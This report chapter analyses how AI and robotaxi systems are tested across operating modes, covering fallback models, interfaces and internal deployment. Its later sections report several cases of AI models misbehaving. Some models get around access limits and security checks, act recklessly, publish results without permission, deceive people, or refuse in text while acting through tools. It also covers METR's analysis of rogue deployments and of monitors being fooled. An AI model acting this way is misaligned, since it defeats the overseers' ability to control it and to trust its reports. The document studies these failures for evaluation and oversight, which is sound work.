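Diagrams, procedures and maps of controllers all depend on what people planned, wrote down or remembered. The running system provides other evidence, including feature flags (switches that turn functions on or off without a new release), access lists that show who can use them, and logs that show which settings were in force in each session. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that developers of autonomous machines do a similar check by comparing their list of operating scenarios with data from systems in the field.

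Lathe's maker could record the settings of every session for a month, group sessions with identical settings, and compare the resulting combinations with its four documented modes. It might find nine combinations. In one, a customer's command approval might still be off because a salesperson disabled it for a demonstration two years ago. In another, the fallback model might be running with an engineer's permissions. The company would then have to document each extra combination as a mode or remove it.

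The comparison should also include combinations of settings that nobody has used yet. If 40 people have access to a flag that switches off monitoring, the unmonitored mode is available even if no logged session has used it.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how undocumented settings accumulate through ordinary decisions. Staff grant exceptions to permissions one at a time, remove alerts that never caught anything, or leave the system prompt unchanged after a model upgrade. When the model changes overnight, the monitoring may still be calibrated to the old one. The researchers recommend that auditors see the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxes, which would be a practical measure of how far a system has moved from its documented design. However, they had no operational data on how common such drift is.

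Logs are also incomplete. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In their model of a typical developer, unmonitored traffic comes mostly from custom or local setups. These setups are also the most likely to be missing from a list of modes.

### Counting configurations

Once evaluators know the settings, they can count the possible configurations. Suppose Lathe has six settings with two values each: model, tools, classifiers, permission checks, monitoring and network access. That gives 2⁶ = 64 configurations, and a third model would raise the number to 96. Hawkins and colleagues warn that defining operating conditions in too little detail hides important differences, while too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

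Pairwise testing reduces the work. Instead of testing every configuration, the team chooses a small set in which every pair of settings appears in all four of its possible combinations. Six settings form 15 pairs, so there are 60 combinations to cover, and each test covers 15 of them at once. Six tests are enough:

| Test | Model | Tools | Classifiers | Permission checks | Monitoring | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
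| 1 | Main | Standard | On | On | On | Closed |
| 2 | Fallback | Standard | Off | On | Off | Closed |
| 3 | Main | Extended | Off | On | On | Open |
| 4 | Fallback | Standard | Off | Off | On | Open |
| 5 | Main | Extended | On | Off | Off | Open |
| 6 | Fallback | Extended | On | Off | Off | Closed |

One pair to verify is permission checks and network access. Tests 1 and 2 have permission checks on and the network closed, while test 3 has them on and the network open. Tests 4 and 5 have permission checks off and the network open, while test 6 has them off and the network closed.

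The table also covers all four combinations of values for each of the other 14 pairs of settings. Test 1 uses the usual value of every setting. Each setting takes its unusual value in three of the other five tests, and no two settings use the same three. Any two groups of three tests chosen from five share at least one test, so both unusual values in a pair appear together in at least one test. Because the groups differ, each unusual value also appears with the other setting's usual value.

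Tests 3 and 4 both cover the case in which one team switches off the classifiers while another opens the network. But six tests can't cover all eight combinations of three two-way settings. For classifiers, monitoring and network access, this table covers only five. No test has the classifiers off, the monitoring off and the network open together. Eight of the 64 configurations contain that combination, and a team could pass all six tests without trying any of them.

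Pairwise testing is good at finding faults that depend on one or two settings, but serious failures tend to involve more, because developers install several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The worst outcome may occur only when several safeguards are off at once, so that nothing blocks a harmful command, nobody sees it, and the network lets it reach outside systems. Some of the 2026 incidents described in the section on testing involved a similar combination.

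Twelve well-chosen tests can cover every combination of three settings. Keeping the six tests and adding the combinations that the hazard study or STPA identified as dangerous takes less testing. Neither approach covers transitions between configurations, and 64 configurations have 64 × 63 = 4,032 of them. A single run in each configuration may also miss a rare failure. A later section discusses how many runs each mode needs.

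### Whether the list is complete

No method can prove that a list of modes is complete, so a developer can only collect evidence about whether it is. Hawkins and colleagues accept a similar limit for autonomous machines, since nobody can describe every scenario on a city street. If the last three comparisons with the logs each revealed a new mode, the list is probably still missing some. If separate teams using different methods arrive at the same list, the developer has more reason to trust it, at least until a new tool or model is added.

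*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics to address the related question of when a developer has tested enough to stop looking for new kinds of failure. The developer draws test tasks at random from a fixed distribution that represents expected use. After each test, the developer records whether the system failed and, if so, whether that kind of failure was new.

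Li and colleagues give a rule for when to stop testing. The developer chooses a confidence level and a threshold for the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. For example, the developer could stop once they are 95% confident that this probability is below 0.5%. They can check the estimate after every test without weakening the guarantee. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave tighter upper limits on this probability than simpler estimates based on a 1953 formula by I. J. Good, which biologists use to estimate unseen species.

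The guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the tasks were drawn. If Lathe's maker draws them all from the main chat product, the guarantee does not cover debugging. Drawing from all four modes in proportion to their use bounds only the overall *R*, which is the average of the modes' own probabilities, weighted by their shares of sessions. A mode with share *q* can still have a probability as high as *ε* / *q*.

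| Mode | Share of sessions | Highest possible chance of a new kind of failure per session, if *R* is below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Main chat | 90% | 0.6% |
| Programming interface | 7% | 7% |
| Fallback | 2% | 25% |
| Debugging | 1% | 50% |
| Maintenance and test | 0% | No limit |

These worst cases assume that all the remaining unseen failures happen in one mode. Still, half of all debugging sessions could produce new kinds of failure even when the overall figure is reassuring. The developer can get a better limit by running the procedure on debugging sessions alone, but nobody can sample a mode that isn't on the list. More testing of the same kind may reveal unseen failures in the tested modes, but it won't reveal untested modes.

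SACE's argument about operation outside the intended context suggests a way to prepare for modes that the search missed. Lathe could compare its settings with an approved list whenever it starts or a setting changes, and refuse to run commands if they don't match. An undocumented mode would then usually cause an interruption that someone reports, instead of an unprotected session. The check would have to run somewhere that engineers can't switch off during debugging, or it would fail in the mode where it is most needed.

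## Fallback modes

If Lathe refuses to run commands because its settings match no approved list, it is in a fallback mode, meaning it has stopped its normal work and is doing something its designers consider safer. Every fallback depends on assumptions about what went wrong and what still works. Two robotaxi incidents in San Francisco show what can happen when those assumptions are wrong.

### Kinds of fallback

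The simplest fallback is to stop. This works if a stopped system harms nobody, which is usually true of a chatbot but often untrue of a car in a traffic lane. Lathe could also do damage by stopping, for example after moving only half of a customer's records to a new database.

A system can also hand over to a person, who has to be available, understand the situation and have time to act. A system with reduced function keeps running with fewer abilities or stricter limits, as when Lathe is allowed to read code but not run it. Switching to another model keeps the service going, but the replacement may have different training, permissions and safeguards.

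Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, combined several of these fallback modes in a scale of five "degraded states". Cruise (2024) included the scale in a filing with a California regulator, as part of an engineering analysis by the consulting firm Exponent.

| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs a repair | Works until the end of its shift |
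| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at a safe place by the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving function | Slows gradually on a secondary system and steers away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving function | Stops quickly in its lane |

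Pulling over leaves a car in a safer place than stopping in its lane, but it requires working steering, sensors and maps. With these fallbacks, the car attempts simpler maneuvers as more of its systems fail, which is sensible as long as it can detect what has failed.

### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the state that an automated car tries to reach when it can't continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, the engineering society SAE's document defining driving automation terms. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible, and J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

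A stopped car can therefore meet the definition and still be in a dangerous place. The definition also leaves out the risk of reaching the stopping place. A car that crosses two lanes to reach the roadside may run a greater risk than it avoids by leaving traffic.

The York guidance on autonomous systems (Hawkins et al.) lists defining and validating a minimum risk strategy as one activity and demonstrating that the system carries it out as another. A car can carry out its strategy exactly as designed and still hurt someone because the strategy was wrong for the situation.

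### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car with nobody on board. The Cruise car braked too late and struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

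Exponent traced the second movement to how the car's collision system had classified the impact. The system classified impacts as front, rear or side based on what the sensors had tracked just before contact. The pedestrian was so close to the car that only her raised leg was in view of the laser sensors, and the system classified the collision as a side impact.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was programmed to respond to a side impact by stopping in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software classified the position as invalid and the car kept driving.

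The car also no longer identified the object as a pedestrian. Exponent found that this did not affect its response, because the collision system treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person. Better pedestrian recognition alone would not have prevented the dragging.

Another fallback ended the movement. The trapped pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, making one wheel turn differently from the others. The software responded to this mismatch 5.8 seconds after the impact by putting the car into a degraded state, without recognising that a person was causing the problem. The car came to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

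The pull-over relied on the assumptions that the car had located the impact correctly, that the map was right, and that nobody was underneath. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

It is less clear whether Cruise had tested the manoeuvre with a person under the car. Exponent mentions no such test in its executive summary, and Cruise redacted much of the technical detail from the public version of the report. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a sequence. Their comments suggest that they hadn't planned for the scenario, but don't prove that nobody had tested it.

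Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. In its recall report to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as pulling over after a collision when the car should stay where it is. It also developed a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and required the company to show how it had tested and validated any changes before the department would consider reinstating them.

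Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote help after any collision. He suggests that designers may have avoided such a wait because Cruise had faced heavy criticism for earlier incidents in which its cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waiting for a person is also dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once.

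### The Waymo cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

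According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but may ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which led to a backlog, and in some cases the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park.

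By Waymo's own account, remote assistance therefore contributed to the stall, but how much is harder to establish. Waymo reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but nobody outside the company knows how many crossings they attempted, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Losing those networks can cut cars off from remote staff, but Waymo's account attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention lost connections.

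Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. The company writes that they worked in smaller outages and that it is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It does not say whether it had tried the procedure with a large part of its fleet requesting confirmation at the same time.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. An engineer could therefore test one car at a thousand dark intersections, with a colleague ready to answer each request, and never see the problem.

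Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each moving car sends a request for help every 100 minutes, and 25 staff each take two minutes to handle a request. The fleet sends at most 10 requests a minute and the staff can handle 12.5, so delays are short. If a power cut makes each moving car send a request every 20 minutes, the fleet sends up to 50 a minute and a queue forms.

Cars that are waiting send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer. If *W* is the number of cars waiting or receiving help,

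(1,000 − *W*) ÷ 20 = 12.5, so *W* = 750.

Three-quarters of the fleet is stopped, and each request takes 750 ÷ 12.5 = 60 minutes to clear. With twice as many staff, 500 cars would still be stopped, for 20 minutes each. The cars and staff work as they did before the power cut, and the only change is that many cars need help at once.

The real situation was probably worse than in this model, because stalled cars also block one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may need to free particular cars before others can move. Remote assistance that handles each car independently is poorly suited to that.

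At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told city supervisors that it had changed its driving system, trained more of its hotline staff and created a way to prioritise urgent problems. SFCTA reports that the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above with real numbers. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, which could knock out traffic lights, damage roads and cut connections at the same time.

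The same problem can affect Lathe. If an outage moves all its customers to the fallback model on a Monday morning, that model needs enough computing capacity for everyone, and customers who normally run jobs through their own software need people ready to approve commands. A test with a few dozen sessions would not reveal a shortage of computing capacity or of people to approve commands.

### When another model answers

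Language-model services usually switch models because the user has reached a limit, a classifier has flagged the conversation, or the main model is unavailable. Documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 give examples of each case. The examples still show how switching works, although both companies have since replaced the models involved.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, includes evaluations of the models that ChatGPT switched to when a user reached a usage limit. Before the limit, ChatGPT used a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. After it, a smaller "mini" version replaced each model. The card focuses on the two full-size models and reports the evaluations of the mini versions in an appendix.

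Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes classifiers that looked for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sometimes flagged harmless conversations. Users whose conversations were flagged could continue with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less dangerous in this area. Sonnet 4 had its own evaluation results from its release in May, so a reader needed both models' results to know what a flagged user could obtain.

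When a model is unavailable, the customer can sometimes choose its replacement. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, described a setting for non-interactive runs that let developers name a second model to use if the first was overloaded. Anthropic could evaluate each model, but the developer decided which two to combine and what permissions the second inherited.

The replacement model is sometimes meant to give better answers than the original. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would move some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The switch changed which model's evaluation results applied to conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm.

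Even if a newer system card names the configuration behind each result, readers still need to know whether a user whose request is blocked receives a refusal or an answer from another model, because those outcomes can produce very different scores.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 biology questions, and a classifier blocks 300 of them from reaching the main model. The main model would answer 90% of both the blocked and unblocked questions correctly. The fallback model answers 60% of the blocked questions correctly.

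| What the developer measures | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Main model with the classifier off | 900 (90%) |
| Main model with the classifier on, counting blocks as wrong | 630 (63%) |
| Main and fallback models together | 630 + 180 = 810 (81%) |
| Fallback model on the blocked questions only | 180 of 300 (60%) |

All four results are correct, but they measure different things. The 90% shows what someone could do with the weights if the classifier failed, while the 81% shows what a customer gets from the service. A developer who publishes only the 81% gives no separate result for either model, and a change to the classifier could change that score even if the models stayed the same.

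### Simpler and rarely used

A company with a limited budget might argue that its fallback model needs less testing than the main one. The fallback is smaller or older, so it can do less harm, and it handles only a small share of sessions. It may also have passed a full evaluation when it was the main model.

Lower ability can make a fallback model safer. Anthropic offered Sonnet 4 because a model that can't design a working weapon is safer to expose to someone who asks for one. But less ability doesn't mean better judgement. An older model may be easier to talk into giving harmful advice, and on many subjects, such as self-harm or fraud, harmful advice requires no special expertise. Cruise's pull-over was much simpler than driving across a city, but it failed because the car misunderstood its situation.

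Rare use is not a strong reason to test a fallback mode less, because the requests that reach it are often unlike ordinary ones. If a classifier sends dangerous-looking requests to the fallback, the fallback is likely to receive a larger share of dangerous requests than the main configuration does.

Suppose the fallback model gives a harmful answer to 5% of hazardous requests and never to harmless ones. Its overall failure rate is then proportional to the share of its requests that are hazardous. The company tests it on ordinary traffic, where 1% of requests are hazardous, and finds a failure rate of 0.05%. But if 40% of the requests that trigger the fallback are hazardous, its failure rate in deployment is 2%, forty times higher.

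The factor of forty is 40% divided by 1%, and it stays the same whether the model fails on 1% or 20% of hazardous requests. A safer fallback model therefore lowers both rates but leaves the test just as misleading.

A share of 40% doesn't require an unusual classifier. In a million ordinary requests, 10,000 are hazardous. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags about 1.4% of the harmless ones sends the fallback 9,000 hazardous requests and about 13,500 harmless ones. A classifier with fewer false alarms would make the selection even stronger:

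| Requests used | Hazardous share | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 1% | 0.5 |
| Flagged, with 1.4% false alarms | 40% | 20 |
| Flagged, with 0.1% false alarms | 90% | 45 |

The better classifier raises the fallback's failure rate, although the number of harmful answers stays the same. With either classifier, 9,000 hazardous requests reach the fallback, and it answers 450 of them harmfully. The company should therefore report the count alongside the rate. Otherwise, it might mistake an improvement in the classifier for a decline in the fallback model.

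Testing on ordinary requests instead of flagged ones also wastes effort. A thousand ordinary requests contain about 10 hazardous ones, so the test has a 61% chance of finding no harmful answers. A thousand flagged requests contain about 400 hazardous ones and would produce around 20 harmful answers.

The fallback's traffic differs from normal traffic by an amount that depends on what triggers the switch. An outage that affects everyone sends the fallback nearly the usual mix of requests, so a test on ordinary traffic would be reasonable if the fallback has enough capacity. A usage limit sends it heavy users, who may have longer conversations and tasks that involve more tools. People can also trigger some switches deliberately. If users learn that the fallback is easier to manipulate, they can use up their allowance to reach it, and the share of hazardous requests will rise after the company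 has finished its tests.

An evaluation from when the fallback was the main model isn't enough to show how it behaves as a fallback, because testers probably ran it on new conversations, with the tools and safeguards of that time. To test it in its present role, the company could save conversations at the point of the switch, with the customer's consent, and let the fallback continue them. The test should keep the permissions and files that the fallback would inherit.

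Lathe's fallback model has no blocking classifier, because the company planned to use it only when the main model was overloaded. If a product manager later decided that blocked customers should get an answer from the fallback model instead of an error message, the requests blocked as dangerous would go to a model with no classifier.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

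Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows high-risk systems to have backup plans but doesn't require them or prescribe a separate test for them. It does require the systems to perform consistently throughout their life, which can naturally be read to include periods when a backup is running. On that reading, a provider who relies on a backup model to show that its system is robust would need evidence that the backup works.

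The requirements apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes that the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it runs on a powerful model. Article 15 also would not apply directly to a robotaxi, because the Act leaves the detailed requirements for road vehicles to separate EU vehicle legislation.

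Providers were originally due to comply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 15 also requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but it doesn't specify whether a backup model needs its own figure. Suppose an employer buys a service that ranks job applicants and switches to an older model during outages. If the instructions give a single accuracy figure, the employer can't tell whether it applies to the older model's rankings.

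## Auxiliary modes: other interfaces and internal use

A fallback model usually has different weights from the model it replaces, but in an auxiliary mode people use the main product's model, or an earlier version of it, through another interface or inside the developer's company. In tests of other interfaces, the main product's results carry over fairly well for short multiple-choice questions and poorly for long or spoken conversations. Timing is also a problem for internal use, because staff may work with a model for weeks before the company publishes any evaluation of it.

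### The same questions through two interfaces

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación and colleagues compared GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT, where it was then the default model for people who weren't logged in, with OpenAI's API version of the same model. They used 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. The 198 from BBQ test for social bias. One describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a cab by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone, without giving enough information to tell. The 203 from SafetyBench cover seven areas of safety, and one asks whether a paragraph is discriminatory.

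The researchers put each question to both interfaces, with and without web search, three times each, which gave 4,812 responses. They collected all the responses within a week to limit the effect of updates. They kept OpenAI's default settings to compare the two interfaces as users encounter them.

| | Correct, API | Correct, chat | Answer varied over three runs, API | Answer varied over three runs, chat |
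|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ, search | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench, search | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

Without search, the API was more accurate than the chat product by less than three points on both benchmarks, and only the SafetyBench gap was statistically significant. Search lowered accuracy in every case, by 1.5 to 7.9 points, and put the chat product 3.8 points ahead on SafetyBench. Search usually affected accuracy more than the interface did, so an evaluator who recorded the interface but not the search setting would usually have missed the larger effect.

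Without search, the chat product was 97% as likely as the API to answer a SafetyBench question correctly. Encarnación and colleagues describe it as roughly half as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds from their statistical model, not a ratio of probabilities.

Two runs of one question can disagree even within a single interface, so a fair comparison has to separate chance from the effect of the interface. Let *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* be the probabilities that the API and the chat product choose option *i*. Two API runs disagree with probability 1 − Σ*pᵢ*², two chat runs with probability 1 − Σ*qᵢ*², and one run from each with probability 1 − Σ*pᵢqᵢ*. The last of these exceeds the average of the other two by

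½ Σ(*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²,

which is zero only if both interfaces choose each option equally often.

On SafetyBench without search, API runs disagreed with each other 4.3% of the time and chat runs 8.2%, an average of about 6.3%. Runs from different interfaces disagreed 10.3% of the time, so the interface accounts for about 4 points. This interface effect is roughly 3 to 4 points in all four conditions. Most of the disagreement between interfaces is therefore ordinary variation between runs, which someone who asked each question only once in each interface would have attributed to the interface.

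The model refused to answer only six times, on four BBQ questions, and it never refused the same question in all three runs on either interface. Encarnación and colleagues conclude that a guardrail is useless if people can get past it by asking again. That is true, but six refusals are too few to compare the interfaces, and the questions are multiple choice, not requests for help with anything dangerous. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 are better evidence about guardrails because they come from harmful requests.

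The two interfaces' answers also differed in ways that accuracy doesn't measure but a user would notice. With search on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both interfaces' answers. On SafetyBench without search, 39.1% of API responses contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of chat responses. These results come from one model family in one week, and the questions are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

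### Longer conversations

The gap between interfaces can be much wider in longer conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions, and ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5 replied for 20 turns. Each model had 14 conversations through the API and 14 in the chat product, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. The research assistants then scored behaviour such as flattery, encouraging a delusion, or suggesting outside help.

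ChatGPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat product, and it suggested outside help about 40 times less often. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference and behaved worse in the chat product. OpenAI offered these API versions so that people could evaluate how the chat models behave, but evaluators can't correct the API results by a fixed amount because the two models differ in opposite directions.

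Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for the ChatGPT-5 API with August results from SpiralBench, the earlier benchmark that supplied their scenarios. In August, bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the API version's name had not changed. The sample was small, at fourteen conversations per combination, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. However, the main results held with either human's grades and with GPT-5's.

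Tests that score only the first reply can also miss failures within a single interface. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated users told a model that they meant to treat themselves and then asked two follow-up questions. An automated judge rated the first reply safe in 2,915 of the 4,000 conversations, but 61.4% of those later contained an unsafe reply, usually the next one. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) likewise reports that safety on the first turn does not reliably predict safety on later turns.

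Conversation length affects comparisons between operating modes, because people may hold short exchanges in one interface and talk for hours in another. A long conversation is not itself a separate mode, since the configuration stays the same. If Lathe's customers use the programming interface for single questions and the chat product for all-day projects, the company should test single questions in the first and long conversations in the second.

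### Voice and tools

People can speak to many models instead of typing. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested four leading models with the same account of an injury after a quarrel, typed and spoken, 30 times each. Every model recommended medical care every time when the user typed. By voice, Claude and Gemini each did so 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times.

Length can't fully explain the drops. Spoken replies tend to be shorter, which leaves less room for advice, but GPT's were about as long as its typed ones, with medians of 113 and 118 words. A drop from 30 to 25 is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty if the true rates were equal. But Grok's drop is far too large to be chance, and all four models moved in the same direction. The experiment's main weakness is that it used a single scenario.

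None of the 120 replies through the API included a question about whether the user was safe. In the typed interface, the number that did ranged from 0 of 30 for Grok to 28 of 30 for Gemini. Lee and colleagues used different model versions for the API tests, so they can't attribute this difference to the interface alone.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested which protections carry over from text to speech, using 22 tasks in English and Chinese. The models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but they were often less fair and less careful with private information such as account numbers. They did much worse when the words were harmless and only the sound revealed a risk, as when a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The most advanced models could usually tell that the speaker was a child when asked directly, and they responded suitably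 when a written note said so, but they often ignored the same fact when they could only hear it.

A text evaluation may be good evidence about only some of a voice product's protections. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tested assistants for wearable cameras, found that most models understood safety problems less well when the user spoke the question instead of typing it, though the drop was smaller for the commercial models.

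Voice can also reduce a system's abilities. In *τ-Voice* (2026), the best voice system completed 51% of tasks with clean audio and 38% with realistic noise and accents, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text. *DuplexWorld* (2026) describes later voice agents as far more capable, so the gap may have narrowed. A developer that relies on text results could overestimate a voice product's abilities, which would make its risk estimate too cautious, and also overestimate the product's care for users, which would make the estimate too optimistic.

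A model with access to tools can refuse a harmful request in its written reply and still carry out the forbidden action through tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that this happened 219 times across six models even when the system prompt stressed safety. A grader who reads only the text would count each of those cases as a safe refusal, so the company would have to grade Lathe's commands as well as its replies.

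### How internal use differs

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that leading AI companies first deploy their most advanced models internally, for weeks or months of testing and further development. Staff therefore use a model that is still changing. They may use it without the classifiers that screen customers' requests, and some may use "helpful-only" versions, which are meant to comply with requests the public version would refuse. The model may also have access to the company's code and servers, which customers could not give it.

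Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic writes that the model's reliability led staff to use it widely, often with "greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models. Affordances here are things the model can do, such as run commands on a server. In a passage reproduced in *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card*, Anthropic warns that more capable models give users a natural incentive to oversee them less closely.

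In rare cases, Mythos Preview took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic considers the final version greatly improved.

### Why an evaluation at release comes too late

If a company evaluates a model only when it releases it to the public, the results come after the period of internal use and may describe different weights from those employees used. Suppose 200 engineers at Lathe's maker each run 10 sessions a day with the next version, five days a week for the six weeks before release, for a total of 60,000 sessions. If the company updates the weights every week and evaluates only the last version, the published evaluation does not cover the versions used in 50,000 of those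 sessions.

Anthropic's system card describes an alignment assessment that the company ran before deploying the model internally. IST reports that this was a new 24-hour review, held before staff could use the model more broadly as an agent. But the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Anthropic found that the long sessions with network access that worried it most were hard to reproduce in a test.

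A one-day review is also unlikely to catch a rare failure. Suppose Lathe's next version does something reckless in 1 of every 2,000 long sessions. A review of 200 such sessions has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰, or about 10%, of catching it. The 200 engineers run 2,000 sessions a day, so after the review they would encounter the failure about once a day, on real systems. A short review is still worth doing because it can rule out frequent failures.

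### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped, then resumed, internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. Pre-deployment evaluations had missed some of the model's unwanted behaviour. The model got around limits on what it could reach and worked past a security check that had blocked it. It often kept trying at obstacles where earlier models had usually stopped.

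OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over longer sessions, gave users more control, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. Checking actions one at a time had not been enough, because individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. But it gives no counts, and the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions in the replay. The test also used situations like those that had prompted the safeguards, so it is better evidence that the safeguards address known problems than that they would catch new ones.

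OpenAI adds that it saw no serious circumvention of safeguards during the several weeks of internal deployment after it restored access. The Hugging Face break-in of the same month began in a test, not in internal deployment.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every failure, so limited, monitored use is a necessary part of finding them. Lathe supports this, since its use by staff produces far more sessions than any review does. But a company can't always undo the failures it finds this way. In one incident, the model published its results outside the company without permission. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

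### Assessing companies instead of releases

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried assessing companies at regular intervals instead of each model as it comes out. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

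METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. In particular, they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR expects rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop as models improve.

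METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they took egregious steps to gain lasting power. Monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic was not monitoring the researcher's notes, and METR thinks monitors reading an AI model's equivalent reasoning would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

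Any company in the pilot could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, and could redact what it had supplied. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

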